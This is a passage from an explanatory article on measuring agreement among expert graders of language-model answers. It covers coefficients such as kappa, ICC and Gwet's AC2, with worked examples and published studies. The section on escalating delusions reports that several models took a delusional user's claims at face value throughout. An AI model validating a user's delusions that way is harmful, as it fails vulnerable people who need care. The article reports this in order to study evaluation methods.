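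More questions can be a better use of experts' time than more grades per answer. Steen and Markert found that, for the same number of grades, studies were more reliable when each grader had a separate set of documents. The pharmacist could give each of the three pharmacologists a different 20 questions instead of having them all grade the same 20. Each would still grade both models, so differences in severity would cancel out when the models were compared, and the study would cover 60 questions for the same effort. But nobody could measure how well the graders agreed, so it would be sensible to give all three at least a few of the same questions.

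### A study with 29,140 grades

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design in which all 47 volunteers graded ten models on the same 62 questions, giving 29,140 grades. The questions covered reasoning, mathematics, coding, conversation, safety and professional knowledge. Each grader spent about 60 hours on the task.

The researchers used a linear regression with terms for the model, the question and the grader. It divided the variance in the grades as follows:

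| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 41% |
| Question | 14% |
| Grader | 9% |
| Everything else | 36% |

The 9% reflects differences in how harshly the graders marked. One of the 47 graders was the harshest, or tied for harshest, on 68% of the combinations of model and question, but the main results held without that person's grades.

The 36% assigned to "everything else" includes more than random noise. It includes differences in how well a model did across subjects (Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.9 on reasoning but only 1.7 on professional knowledge) and any preference a grader had for a particular model, because the regression had no term for either. It also includes differences between the answers themselves. Each grader collected a separate set of answers from the models, so two graders who gave the same model different grades may have been reading different answers.

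When the researchers averaged the 47 grades for each model and question, the share of variation explained by the choice of model rose to 52%, because averaging removes most of the variation between graders. Both this figure and the earlier one depend on which models were compared, so neither is a general measure of how much the choice of model matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 3, while the other eight models averaged 1.8 to 1.9. The researchers' test of those eight alone implies that the choice of model explained less than 2% of the variation in their averages for each question. A study of ten similar models would have found that the choice of model explained little of the variation, even if the graders had been equally careful.

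The study's main limit is that graders scored each answer on how well it matched a single reference answer, not on whether it was correct. Experts wrote and checked the reference answers. A 5 meant that the answer captured all the key elements of the reference, and a 1 meant that it had nothing meaningful in common with the reference or that the model had refused to answer. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer with a different emphasis could score low. The graders came from fields such as software, law and healthcare, and each graded all six subjects, so they often had to rely on the reference.

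The eight leading models' averages below 2 may therefore be due more to the references than to the models' mistakes. The researchers argue that writing style can't explain the results, because the gap between the top two models and the rest varied greatly between questions whose references had the same style. But the references could still have covered different points from the answers. Automatic measures of similarity to the reference explained less than 2% of the variation in the grades, and more similar answers tended to score slightly lower, which is also puzzling. The researchers recommend using several valid references for each question, which would help to separate wrong answers from those that are merely different.

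## How is agreement between graders measured?

Researchers usually have at least two people grade some of the same answers, then report how well the graders agreed as a single number, called an agreement coefficient. Several coefficients are in common use, and they can give values from below 0 to nearly 1 for the same set of grades. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that values from different coefficients are not always comparable, because each formula makes different assumptions.

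### Counting matching grades

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of answers to which two graders gave the same score. Agreement within one point also counts near misses, such as a 4 and a 5. Both figures are easy to understand, but chance can inflate them. Two people who picked grades from 1 to 5 at random would match on about 20% of answers and come within one point on 52%. If they picked only 4s and 5s, they would come within one point every time.

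Graders agree by chance even more often when one grade is very common. If two graders each give a 5 to 94% of the answers, chosen at random, they will still match on about 89% of the answers. Chance-corrected coefficients are meant to remove this part of the agreement.

### Cohen's kappa and its weighted versions

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced the best-known correction in 1960:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

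A Cohen's kappa of 1 means the two graders agreed perfectly, 0 means they agreed as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agreed less often than that. To calculate chance agreement, researchers multiply the share of answers one grader scored 1 by the share the other scored 1, do the same for grades 2 through 5, and add the five products.

Suppose two pharmacologists each grade the same 50 answers for the hospital pharmacist. Both give a 5 to 22 answers and a 4 to another 22. On the other six, one gives a 5 and the other a 4, with each grader giving the higher score three times. They therefore agree exactly on 44 of the 50 answers, or 88%. Each grader gave half the answers a 5 and half a 4, so they would be expected to agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, by chance. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76, so the graders achieved 76% of the possible improvement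 over chance.

Cohen's kappa suits two graders who sort answers into unordered categories, such as types of error. On a five-point scale, it ignores how far apart the grades are, so a 5 and a 4 count as a complete disagreement, just like a 5 and a 1. Weighted kappa uses the same formula but gives partial credit for grades that are close. The credit falls in proportion to either the gap between the grades (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights).

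| Gap between the two grades | Credit with linear weights | Credit with quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

With quadratic weights, a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap, compared with four times for linear weights. Quadratic weights therefore suit a study in which a single large disagreement could mean that one expert missed a dangerous error. They also tend to give higher values when most disagreements are small, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the paper states the weights. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends weighted kappa, or a weighted version of Krippendorff's alpha, for ratings on Likert-type scales.

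### Three or more graders

Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to panels of more than two graders. For each answer, researchers calculate the share of pairs of graders who gave the same grade. When the three pharmacologists gave the grapefruit answer a 4, a 4 and a 3, one of the three pairs matched, so that answer's agreement was one-third. The average over all the answers is the observed agreement. To calculate the chance agreement, researchers pool the whole panel's grades across all the answers, square the share of each grade and add up the squares.

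Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the grades, so 4, 4 and 1 would also count as one-third. It also needs the same number of grades for every answer. Krippendorff's alpha has neither limitation. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

**alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance**

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders and with missing grades, so it suits panels where experts have each skipped a few answers. Researchers choose how it measures the size of a disagreement. They can square the gap between two grades or use an ordinal version, which depends on how many of the panel's grades lie between the two.

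### Absolute agreement and consistency

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats the grades as ordinary numbers. It divides their variance into differences between the answers, differences in severity between the graders, and leftover variation that neither explains. Two versions answer different questions:

**ICC for absolute agreement = answers / (answers + graders + leftover)**

**ICC for consistency = answers / (answers + leftover)**

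Suppose a lenient grader scores 40 answers, giving ten each of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a strict grader scores each answer one point lower. The two never agree on a score, but they rank the answers in the same order.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
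| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.72 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |

The consistency version is 1 because it ignores differences in severity, and these two graders differ only in severity. An ordinary correlation coefficient would also be 1, which is why James cautions against reading correlation as agreement.

Consistency is enough for comparing models in a crossed design, where the same people grade every model and differences in how strictly they grade largely cancel out. Absolute agreement matters if researchers count the answers graded 4 or more, or if different people grade different models. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine* (Alshahrani, Alsabaani and colleagues, 2026), two investigators graded 75 answers on three-point scales. The researchers chose absolute agreement because they wanted the investigators to assign the same scores, not just rank the answers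 in the same order. They also reported quadratic weighted kappas of 0.88 for accuracy and 0.91 for completeness.

Kendall's W measures only whether graders rank the answers alike, so it would also be 1 for the strict and lenient graders. If m graders each rank n answers, the formula is:

**W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))**

To find S, researchers add up each answer's ranks, then sum the squared differences between these totals and their average. W suits studies that ask experts to rank answers. Tied grades require a correction to the formula. For two graders whose rankings are unrelated, W averages 0.5 instead of 0.

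### One grader or the average of several

An ICC can describe a single grader's scores or the average score of a panel. For the average of k graders, the formulas divide the grader and leftover parts of the variance by k, because the graders' errors partly cancel out. The ICC for the average is therefore higher than the single-grader ICC whenever the single-grader ICC is between 0 and 1.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026), four trained psychology students graded 449 replies from 15 models. Each model received the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who slowly became delusional. The main scale ran from 1, for a reply that took the user's claims at face value, to 4, for one that consistently treated them as signs of a mental health problem. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.820 for a single grader and 0.948 for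 the average of all four.

The gap was wider for grades of how often a reply gave general information about mental health. The ICC was 0.280 for a single grader and 0.609 for the graders' average. Reporting only 0.609 would hide how poorly the individual graders agreed. Sterna and colleagues judged these grades too unreliable for their main analysis.

The averaged version is appropriate when a study's conclusions are based only on averages over the same number of graders. It would be misleading if three experts graded a small sample to test agreement and one of them then graded everything else, because those remaining grades are only as reliable as one person's.

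Papers often label the version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) with a short code. In ICC(2,1), the 2 means the formula treats the graders as a random sample from a larger pool, and the 1 means the result applies to a single grader's scores. ICC(2,k) applies to the average of k graders' scores. ICC(3,1) treats the study's graders as the only ones of interest and usually measures consistency. ICC(1,1) is for studies in which a different set of graders scores each answer.

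### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

Kappa can be low even when graders agree on nearly everything, so the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another correction for chance agreement. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Gwet blamed the way kappa calculates chance agreement. Cohen's method assumes that every grade could have come from chance. Gwet assumed that graders are sure about some answers and guess at random on the rest, so only the guesses can match by luck.

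Nobody can observe which grades were guesses, so Gwet estimated their share from how spread out the grades are. An even spread suggests a lot of guessing, and a pile of identical grades suggests very little. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For K possible grades, where p is the share of all grades at one point of the scale:

**chance agreement in AC1 = sum of p(1 − p) over all the grades / (K − 1)**

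AC1 is for categories with no order. AC2 adds the same partial credit as weighted kappa, so it suits five-point scales. Its chance term is AC1's chance term multiplied by the sum of the credits in the K × K table of possible pairs of grades, then divided by K. Both measures work for two or more graders and allow for missing grades. Real Statistics' *Gwet’s AC2 Basic Concepts* explains that the observed agreement uses only answers with at least two grades, while the chance term uses every answer with at least one.

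### Fifty answers and two opposite results

The two pharmacologists now grade 50 answers to easier questions, and nearly all of the answers are excellent:

| | Grader 2 gives 5 | Grader 2 gives 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader 1 gives 5** | 44 | 3 | 47 |
| **Grader 1 gives 4** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | 47 | 3 | 50 |

The two graders again agree exactly on 88% of the answers and never differ by more than one point. But each grader now gives 94% of the answers a 5 and the other 6% a 4, so the agreement expected by chance under Cohen's kappa is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.8872. The observed agreement of 0.88 is slightly lower, so kappa is negative.

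Quadratic weights do not change kappa here. They count each of the six one-grade disagreements as 15/16 of an agreement, which raises observed agreement to 0.88 + 0.12 × 15/16 = 0.9925. Chance agreement also rises, to 0.99295. When graders use only two neighbouring grades, every disagreement is the same size, so any choice of weights scales observed and chance disagreement by the same factor and leaves kappa the same.

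For AC1, the sum of p(1 − p) is 0.94 × 0.06 + 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128. Dividing this by 4, one less than the number of grades, gives a chance agreement of 0.0282. For AC2, the quadratic credits for all 25 possible pairs of grades add up to 18.75, so the chance agreement is 0.0282 × 18.75 / 5, or 0.106.

| Measure | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.8872 | −0.06 |
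| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.9925 | 0.99295 | −0.06 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.028 | 0.88 |
| AC2, quadratic | 0.9925 | 0.106 | 0.99 |

The results are opposite almost entirely because the two methods estimate chance agreement differently. The many 5s raise Cohen's estimate of how often graders would match by luck, but they lower Gwet's, because Gwet treated such concentrated scores as a sign that graders rarely guessed. Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

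Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the ICC have the same problem as Cohen's kappa, and all come out between −0.05 and −0.07 for this table. Comparing the two sets of 50 answers shows what each coefficient responds to:

| Measure | Half 5s and half 4s | Nearly all 5s |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.76 | −0.06 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.76 | −0.05 |
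| Kendall's W, corrected for ties | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| AC1 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| AC2, quadratic | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the first set, each grader gave 25 answers a 4, and 22 of these were the same answers, so the graders could evidently recognise the same weaker answers. In the second set, each grader gave three answers a 4, and none of these were the same. Their 88% agreement was the lowest possible with three 4s each. Kappa is negative for the second set, which correctly reflects this, but AC2 is 0.99 for both sets.

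### The case against each coefficient

The main complaint about kappa is that it becomes unstable when nearly all the grades are the same. If the pharmacologists had agreed on one of their three 4s, kappa would have been 0.29 instead of −0.06. If they had agreed on all three, it would have been 1, so three of each grader's 50 grades can move kappa from worse than chance to perfect agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) compared the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients, citing kappa's well-documented statistical problems. Gwet was one of the researchers.

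Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, argue that AC1 has a worse fault. In the simplest case, where two graders answer yes or no, AC1's chance term equals the probability that two independent graders with the same share of yeses would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which Vach and Gerke call "counterintuitive". As one answer becomes more common, chance agreement becomes more likely, but AC1 rises for the same observed agreement.

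In one of Vach and Gerke's examples, each grader says yes to 90% of cases and the two agree on 80%. This is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, because the graders never say no to the same case. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke also think critics have exaggerated kappa's problems, since any sensible measure has to depend on how common each grade is.

AC2 can be just as insensitive. Randomly shuffling one pharmacologist's 50 grades among the easy answers would still give an average AC2 of about 0.99. AC2 therefore shows that the pharmacist would get similar scores whichever grader they used, but it cannot show that the graders noticed anything about the individual answers.

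AC2 also depends on how many points the scale has, even if graders don't use most of them. The value of 0.99 assumes five points. If software counted only the two grades that appear in the table, AC2 would fall to 0.86.

The choice of coefficient should therefore depend on what the grades are for. If the pharmacist only wants the model's average grade, the graders' near-identical scores are reassuring, and AC2 reflects this agreement. If the pharmacist wants to find the answers that need correcting, kappa is more relevant, but each grader gave only three 4s, which is too few to measure how well the graders identify such answers. Whichever coefficient is used, measuring this would require the graders to see more answers with real faults.

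### The kappa paradox in published studies

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, print enough statistics to show the effect clearly. They used the model DeepSeek V3 to break Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and summarise each one. Two experts in tax law had developed guidelines together and practised on other judgments. They then independently graded the model's text on 28 issues, from 1 to 5, for nine qualities. These are the results for six of them:

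| Quality | Exact agreement | Within one point | AC2 | Weighted kappa, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality of the issue | 64.3% | 92.9% | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Legal language | 89.3% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Form of the summary | 78.6% | 100% | 0.98 | −0.11 |
| Completeness of the summary | 85.7% | 92.9% | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Satisfaction with the facts | 82.1% | 89.3% | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | Undefined |

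The grades for the form of the summary follow the same pattern as those for the pharmacologists' 50 easy answers. The experts' mean grades were 4.86 and 4.93. Together with the agreement figures, these means imply that one expert gave four 4s and the other gave two, never on the same issue, and that all their other grades were 5s. For the outcome, every grade was a 5, so chance agreement was 100% and kappa is undefined, because its formula divides zero by zero.

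Generality had the lowest exact agreement and AC2 of the nine qualities, but the second-highest kappa. One expert graded it more strictly, with a mean of 4.32 against the other's 4.75, but the grades varied enough to show that the two experts often found the same issues too broad or too narrow.

Piccioli and colleagues relied on AC2, which never fell below 0.93, and called kappa unstable and uninformative on its own in these conditions. Because so few grades were below 5, they were right not to treat a negative kappa as proof of bad grading. But AC2 is also weak evidence for their conclusion that the experts shared one view of the text. AC2 for scientific accuracy was 0.94, even though the experts differed by at least two points on three of the 28 issues.

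Sterna and colleagues saw the same effect in Krippendorff's alpha. Over all 15 models, alpha for the main scale was 0.761. For individual models, it was as high as 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose replies changed a great deal over the 30 days, and negative for four models that took the user's claims at face value throughout. The graders gave those four models' replies almost only 1s and, as Sterna and colleagues note, agreed on them most. With so little variation, a few stray 2s were enough to push the observed disagreement above the level expected by chance.

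A lack of variation can also produce a perfect agreement score. In *LLMs in Medical Education for Autism Caregivers* (Akhund, Alsaleh and colleagues, 2026), three experts graded each model's answers to 24 questions about autism for accuracy on a three-point scale. They gave identical grades on every question for Gemini and for ChatGPT, so the ICC for a single grader was 1.000 for both models, compared with 0.631 for DeepSeek.

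Gemini's perfect ICC depended on one answer. Its mean of 2.96 and minimum of 2 imply that 23 answers got a 3 from everyone and one got a 2 from everyone. The ICC would have fallen from 1 to 0.5 if one expert had given that answer a 3, and to 0 if two had. If all three had, the ICC would have been undefined, although the experts would still have agreed completely. The published confidence interval, from 1.000 to 1.000, does not reflect this sensitivity to a single answer.

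Pooling grades for different qualities can hide weaker agreement on one of them. For *ChatGPT-Generated Advice on Sun Protection and Skin Cancer Prevention* (2026), Qeyam and Al-Rusan, both dermatologists, graded nine answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and relevance. They reported a linear weighted kappa of 0.80 for all 36 pairs of grades together. They disagreed only about completeness, and their published grades give a kappa of 0.47 for that quality. For accuracy and clarity, every grade was a 5, so kappa is undefined. The pooled kappa is high largely because both dermatologists scored completeness lower than the other qualities, so it mostly reflects agreement about which quality was weakest rather than about which answers were incomplete.

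### What "substantial" agreement means

Many papers translate their coefficients into words, using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 for kappa:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries of their bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. The bands do not carry over to other coefficients. For the 50 easy answers, they would label agreement on the same grades "poor" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC2. Vach and Gerke object to using the bands for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also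 advises against it.

Papers use different thresholds to label ICC values. Qeyam and Al-Rusan call an ICC of 0.85 excellent because their threshold is 0.75. Akhund and colleagues would call it good, since they reserve "excellent" for values above 0.90.

How much agreement is enough depends on how the grades will be used, so a label such as "good" can't settle the question. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth lines in children's shed teeth, points out that agreement considered good in psychology might be unacceptable in medicine or forensic work. A kappa of 0.7 might be adequate for comparing two models over hundreds of questions, but worrying if a single grader decides whether a drug warning is safe to publish.

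### What to report

A paper should name the coefficient and its exact version, preferably in words, because the codes can be ambiguous. Qeyam and Al-Rusan, for example, label their statistic ICC(2,1) but describe a mixed-effects model, for which the first number is usually 3. "ICC for absolute agreement, one grader" would be clearer. For weighted measures, the paper should also give the type of weights and the number of points on the scale.

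Readers need to know how many graders there were, how many answers they graded in common, and whether the agreement coefficient comes from grades given before any discussion. Calculating a separate coefficient for each quality, such as scientific accuracy or reasoning, avoids the problem with pooling grades across qualities.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. In the autism study, the ICC for the understandability of Gemini's answers was 0.446, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.765. That range is compatible with anything from almost no agreement to fairly good agreement. But an interval can be misleadingly narrow when the grades barely vary. A common way to calculate the interval is to draw thousands of new samples from the graded answers and recalculate the coefficient for each one. For the pharmacologists' 50 easy answers, no sample could give a kappa above 0,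 because no answer got a 4 from both graders.

The table of grades is the best protection against such problems, because it shows how the graders disagreed. When Sterna and colleagues had two people re-check 43 replies for advice to seek professional help or to stop using the chatbot, the kappas were 0.68 and 0.90. The printed tables also show that one person was stricter in all nine disagreements, which can't be seen from the kappas alone.

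Reporting more than one coefficient takes little extra work, because irrCAC, a package for the statistical software R, calculates kappa, alpha, AC1 and exact agreement from a single table. For the easy questions, the pharmacist could write: "Two pharmacologists independently graded 50 answers from 1 to 5. They agreed exactly on 44 and within one point on all 50. Each gave three 4s, but never to the same answer. Quadratic weighted kappa was −0.06, and AC2 with quadratic weights on five points was 0.99."

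## How closely do experts agree in practice?

Experts who grade the same answers sometimes agree almost completely and sometimes hardly at all. Much of this variation comes from what they are judging. Two consultants checking a diagnosis against a reference answer have less to disagree about than two psychiatrists deciding whether a chatbot replied well to a suicidal user.

### Results from five studies

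Agreement was high in two studies that gave graders a firm reference to check answers against. In *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support* (Ulutaş and Pekmezci, 2026), two consultants scored three models' answers to 100 textbook cases. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models were asked to work out hidden equations from data, and five researchers judged how much of each equation the models had found.

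Agreement was weaker when graders judged plans or advice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) tested AI agents that choose experiments to find out how a chemical reaction works, and two researchers with chemistry expertise graded the agents' reasoning. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) recruited 16 practising managers to grade a model's business recommendations. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists grade chatbots' replies to invented users with mental health problems.

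| Study | What experts graded | Graders and shared items | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulutaş and Pekmezci | Case answers, total of four 1-to-6 scores | 2 graders, 100 cases, 3 models | ICC, absolute agreement | 0.89 |
| Huang and colleagues | Recovery of a hidden equation, five levels | 5 graders, 135 equations | Quadratic weighted kappa, each pair of graders | 0.74 to 0.90 |
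| Kuroki and colleagues | Predictions about an experiment, 0 to 2 | 2 graders, 60 pieces of reasoning | Spearman correlation | 0.65 |
| Ozturk Birim and colleagues | Business advice, four 1-to-5 scores | 16 graders, 10 recommendations | Spearman correlation, mean over all pairs | 0.16 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Mental health replies, eight 1-to-5 scores | 3 graders, 360 replies | ICC, absolute agreement, one grader | 0.27 |

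These results cannot be used to rank the panels by agreement. The psychiatrists' 0.27 reflects differences in how severely graders scored, which the managers' 0.16 leaves out, so the two figures cannot show which panel agreed less. Even two ICCs are hard to compare if one study's answers varied more in quality than the other's.

### What helped graders agree

In the laboratory-medicine study, specialists prepared a template for each case before grading began, setting out the essential diagnosis, the minimum explanation a grader should accept, and the range of acceptable tests and treatments. The two consultants also practised together on ten cases. Their agreement was high even for single scores, with ICCs of 0.84 to 0.87, so it did not depend only on adding four scores together.

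The choice of cases probably also increased agreement. They came from a textbook for medical students and junior doctors, which presents the relevant facts of each case coherently and then gives an answer. Ulutaş and Pekmezci point out that real patients may have incomplete histories and contradictory test results. Two consultants might agree less about such patients, even with the same scale and practice.

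Huang and colleagues showed their graders the hidden equation beside the model's attempt. The anchors referred to things a grader could find on the page. The middle level, for example, meant that the model had recovered the published form of the equation but not the terms the researchers had added. The same five graders also did two simpler tasks. When they checked whether individual scientific requirements were met, the kappas for pairs of graders ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. When they decided whether a formula a model had recalled matched the published one, the range was 0.62 to 0.88.

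The researchers chose the equations so that all levels of quality were well represented. This avoided the low kappas that can result when nearly all grades are the same, but it means the figures describe a deliberately varied sample. Weighted kappa can also be high despite many small disagreements. It was 0.84 between a model judge and the experts' combined grades, yet the grades matched exactly on only two-thirds of the equations. Nearly all the other grades were one level apart.

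### When the answers are too similar to rank

The 16 managers each gave 40 grades, averaging 4.58 out of 5 overall. Correlations between pairs of managers ranged from −0.24 to 0.88. Because so many grades were at the top of the scale, each correlation depended on a few lower ones, as kappa did for the pharmacologists' 50 easy answers.

The low average correlation therefore does not prove that the managers saw the advice differently. The share of grades within a point of each other would help show whether they did. But some real disagreement is likely, because one of the four scales measured how much a manager agreed with the recommended action. In one scenario, some users have become emotionally dependent on a company's AI companion, and the company can expand quickly, add safeguards or require medical oversight. A manager who preferred another option could give a low grade without finding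 any error in the advice.

Management experts can agree on some tasks. Earlier in the same study, three academics sorted 15 scenarios by type of decision and type of ambiguity, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.731. However, they were sorting cases into defined categories rather than saying what a company should do.

A similar lack of spread may explain a puzzle in the chemistry study. The two graders gave an agent's predictions a 2 for describing what a chemist would observe under each possible reaction mechanism, and a 1 for distinguishing only broad families of mechanisms. They also scored whether the proposed experiment would test the right feature of the reaction. Kuroki and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two graders' scores for single pieces of reasoning, and again after averaging six grades for each of the ten models.

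| What experts graded | Correlation for single pieces of reasoning | Correlation for model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Choice of experiment | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Averaging should cancel out some random error and so raise the correlation, as it did for predictions, but the correlation for choice of experiment fell. This could be chance, because with only ten models the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.60 runs from −0.26 to 0.91. The models may also have been too similar for their averages to rank them clearly. Two model judges had both given the top score for choice of experiment to 21 of the 48 pieces of reasoning that neither had written, and they had not both given a zero to any.

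### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Lack of spread explains less of the disagreement in the mental health study, where one psychiatrist's average grade could be more than a point and a half below another's. Jafari and colleagues had four models reply to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. The psychiatrists did not know which model had written each reply. They had detailed anchors for every scale and spent 90 minutes discussing the anchors and practising before they graded alone.

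Agreement was poor on all eight qualities. The table shows five of them, with each psychiatrist's mean grade:

| Quality | A | B | C | ICC, one grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Severity of potential harm (5 = no harm) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |

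Of these, correctness is the closest to an accuracy grade, and its ICC was only 0.204. The psychiatrists had difficulty agreeing on correctness as well as on qualities such as empathy, which might seem more subjective.

The researchers emphasise that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous subjects. They measured disagreement as the average distance of a reply's three grades from their mean. Grades of 4, 4 and 3 give 0.44, and grades of 5, 4 and 3 give 0.67. Disagreement averaged 0.60 for replies that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Seven of the ten replies with the most disagreement were about suicide or self-harm.

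However, the psychiatrists disagreed most about psychosis replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, slightly more than about replies on suicide. The differences between subjects were also modest. Even for ADHD, the typical disagreement was about as large as one psychiatrist scoring a point away from the other two. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but this is weaker evidence if the researchers chose to compare these two subjects after seeing the results for all ten.

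### Was the disagreement systematic?

Jafari and colleagues call the disagreement systematic because it tended to go in the same direction. Psychiatrist A graded higher than psychiatrist C in 52% of their comparisons and lower in only 15%. If both had applied the same standard and differed only through random error, the two percentages would have been about equal.

The clearest disagreement was on the boundaries scale, which covers how well a reply explains the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help. Grader C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while Grader A mostly gave 3s, 4s and 5s. In an interview after the grading, C said that a reply had to state explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional to get a high grade. A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy.

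This is convincing evidence that the two applied different rules. It is weaker evidence that the two ranked the replies in opposite orders, which the researchers suggest when they write that one psychiatrist's high scores went with others' low scores. They cite a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203, but a large difference in severity can make alpha negative even when graders rank the answers in the same order. They also report that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4. But C also gave a 2 in 89% of the other cases, so C's grade depended very little on A's.

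The interviews suggested that each psychiatrist had a different priority:

- A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone.
- B cared most about whether the user would feel understood and go on to seek help.
- C stressed that the same reply could suit one culture and be wrong for another, and that a chatbot knows little about the user's situation.

These priorities explain the grades for boundaries well, since C's concern about what a chatbot cannot know is a good reason to insist on a disclaimer. They explain the grades for harm less well. On the study's printed scale, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's high harm grades mean that C considered the replies the least harmful, unless C used the scale backwards. Jafari and colleagues instead treat those grades as a sign that C saw more danger than the others. B, whose priority was engagement, graded harm most strictly, even though A put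 safety first.

The anchors may also have caused some of the disagreement. A 2 for boundaries meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", which combines two faults. A 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation to seek professional care when needed. A reply that recommended seeing a doctor, had no disclaimer and did not overstep would fit neither description. C could give it a 2 for the missing disclaimer, while A could give it a 4 for the recommendation. Separate yes-or-no questions about the disclaimer and the recommendation would probably have removed much of this disagreement.

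The psychiatrists might still have disagreed about whether a disclaimer matters. Jafari and colleagues argue that more practice cannot settle such questions and could pressure graders into conforming. That is a good argument against forcing the psychiatrists to agree on what a chatbot should do, but it doesn't rule out that clearer anchors would help them agree on what a reply contains.

### Agreeing on the reasons but not the score

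Experts can notice the same strengths and weaknesses in a piece of work and still give it different grades. *Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) had three models evaluate 12 school science units on nine criteria. For each criterion, a model gave a score from 0 to 3 and explained its reasoning. Two experts in science education then marked whether they agreed with the score and, separately, with the reasoning.

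| Model | Experts agreed with the score | Experts agreed with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.0% | 81.6% |
| All three | 69.6% | 86.1% |

These figures measure agreement between experts and models, not between the two experts. Most of the gap between agreement with scores and agreement with reasoning comes from Claude, which graded much more strictly than the other models. Without Claude, the experts agreed with 85.7% of scores and 88.4% of reasoning. Claude's results are still informative because the experts usually accepted its reasoning about a unit while rejecting its score. Experts may also find reasoning easier to accept than a score, since they can agree with a paragraph that leaves something out.

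Agreement between the experts was only moderate, with kappas of 0.49 for earth science, 0.47 for life science and 0.29 for physical science. In one physical science lesson, children had to build sculptures that balance on a point. One expert gave it a 3 because the children predicted, tested and revised their designs. The other gave it a 1 because nobody prompted the children to use ideas such as force, and thought the lesson might be closer to arts and crafts.

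Both descriptions of the lesson could be true. The experts disagreed about whether children can do science without naming the concepts, and the scores alone would not have shown this. The hospital pharmacist could likewise find out why graders disagree by asking each pharmacologist to write one sentence explaining any grade below 5. If only one grader mentions the error about pravastatin, the other may have missed it. If both mention it and still give different grades, they disagree about how much it matters.

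### Telling noise from principled disagreement

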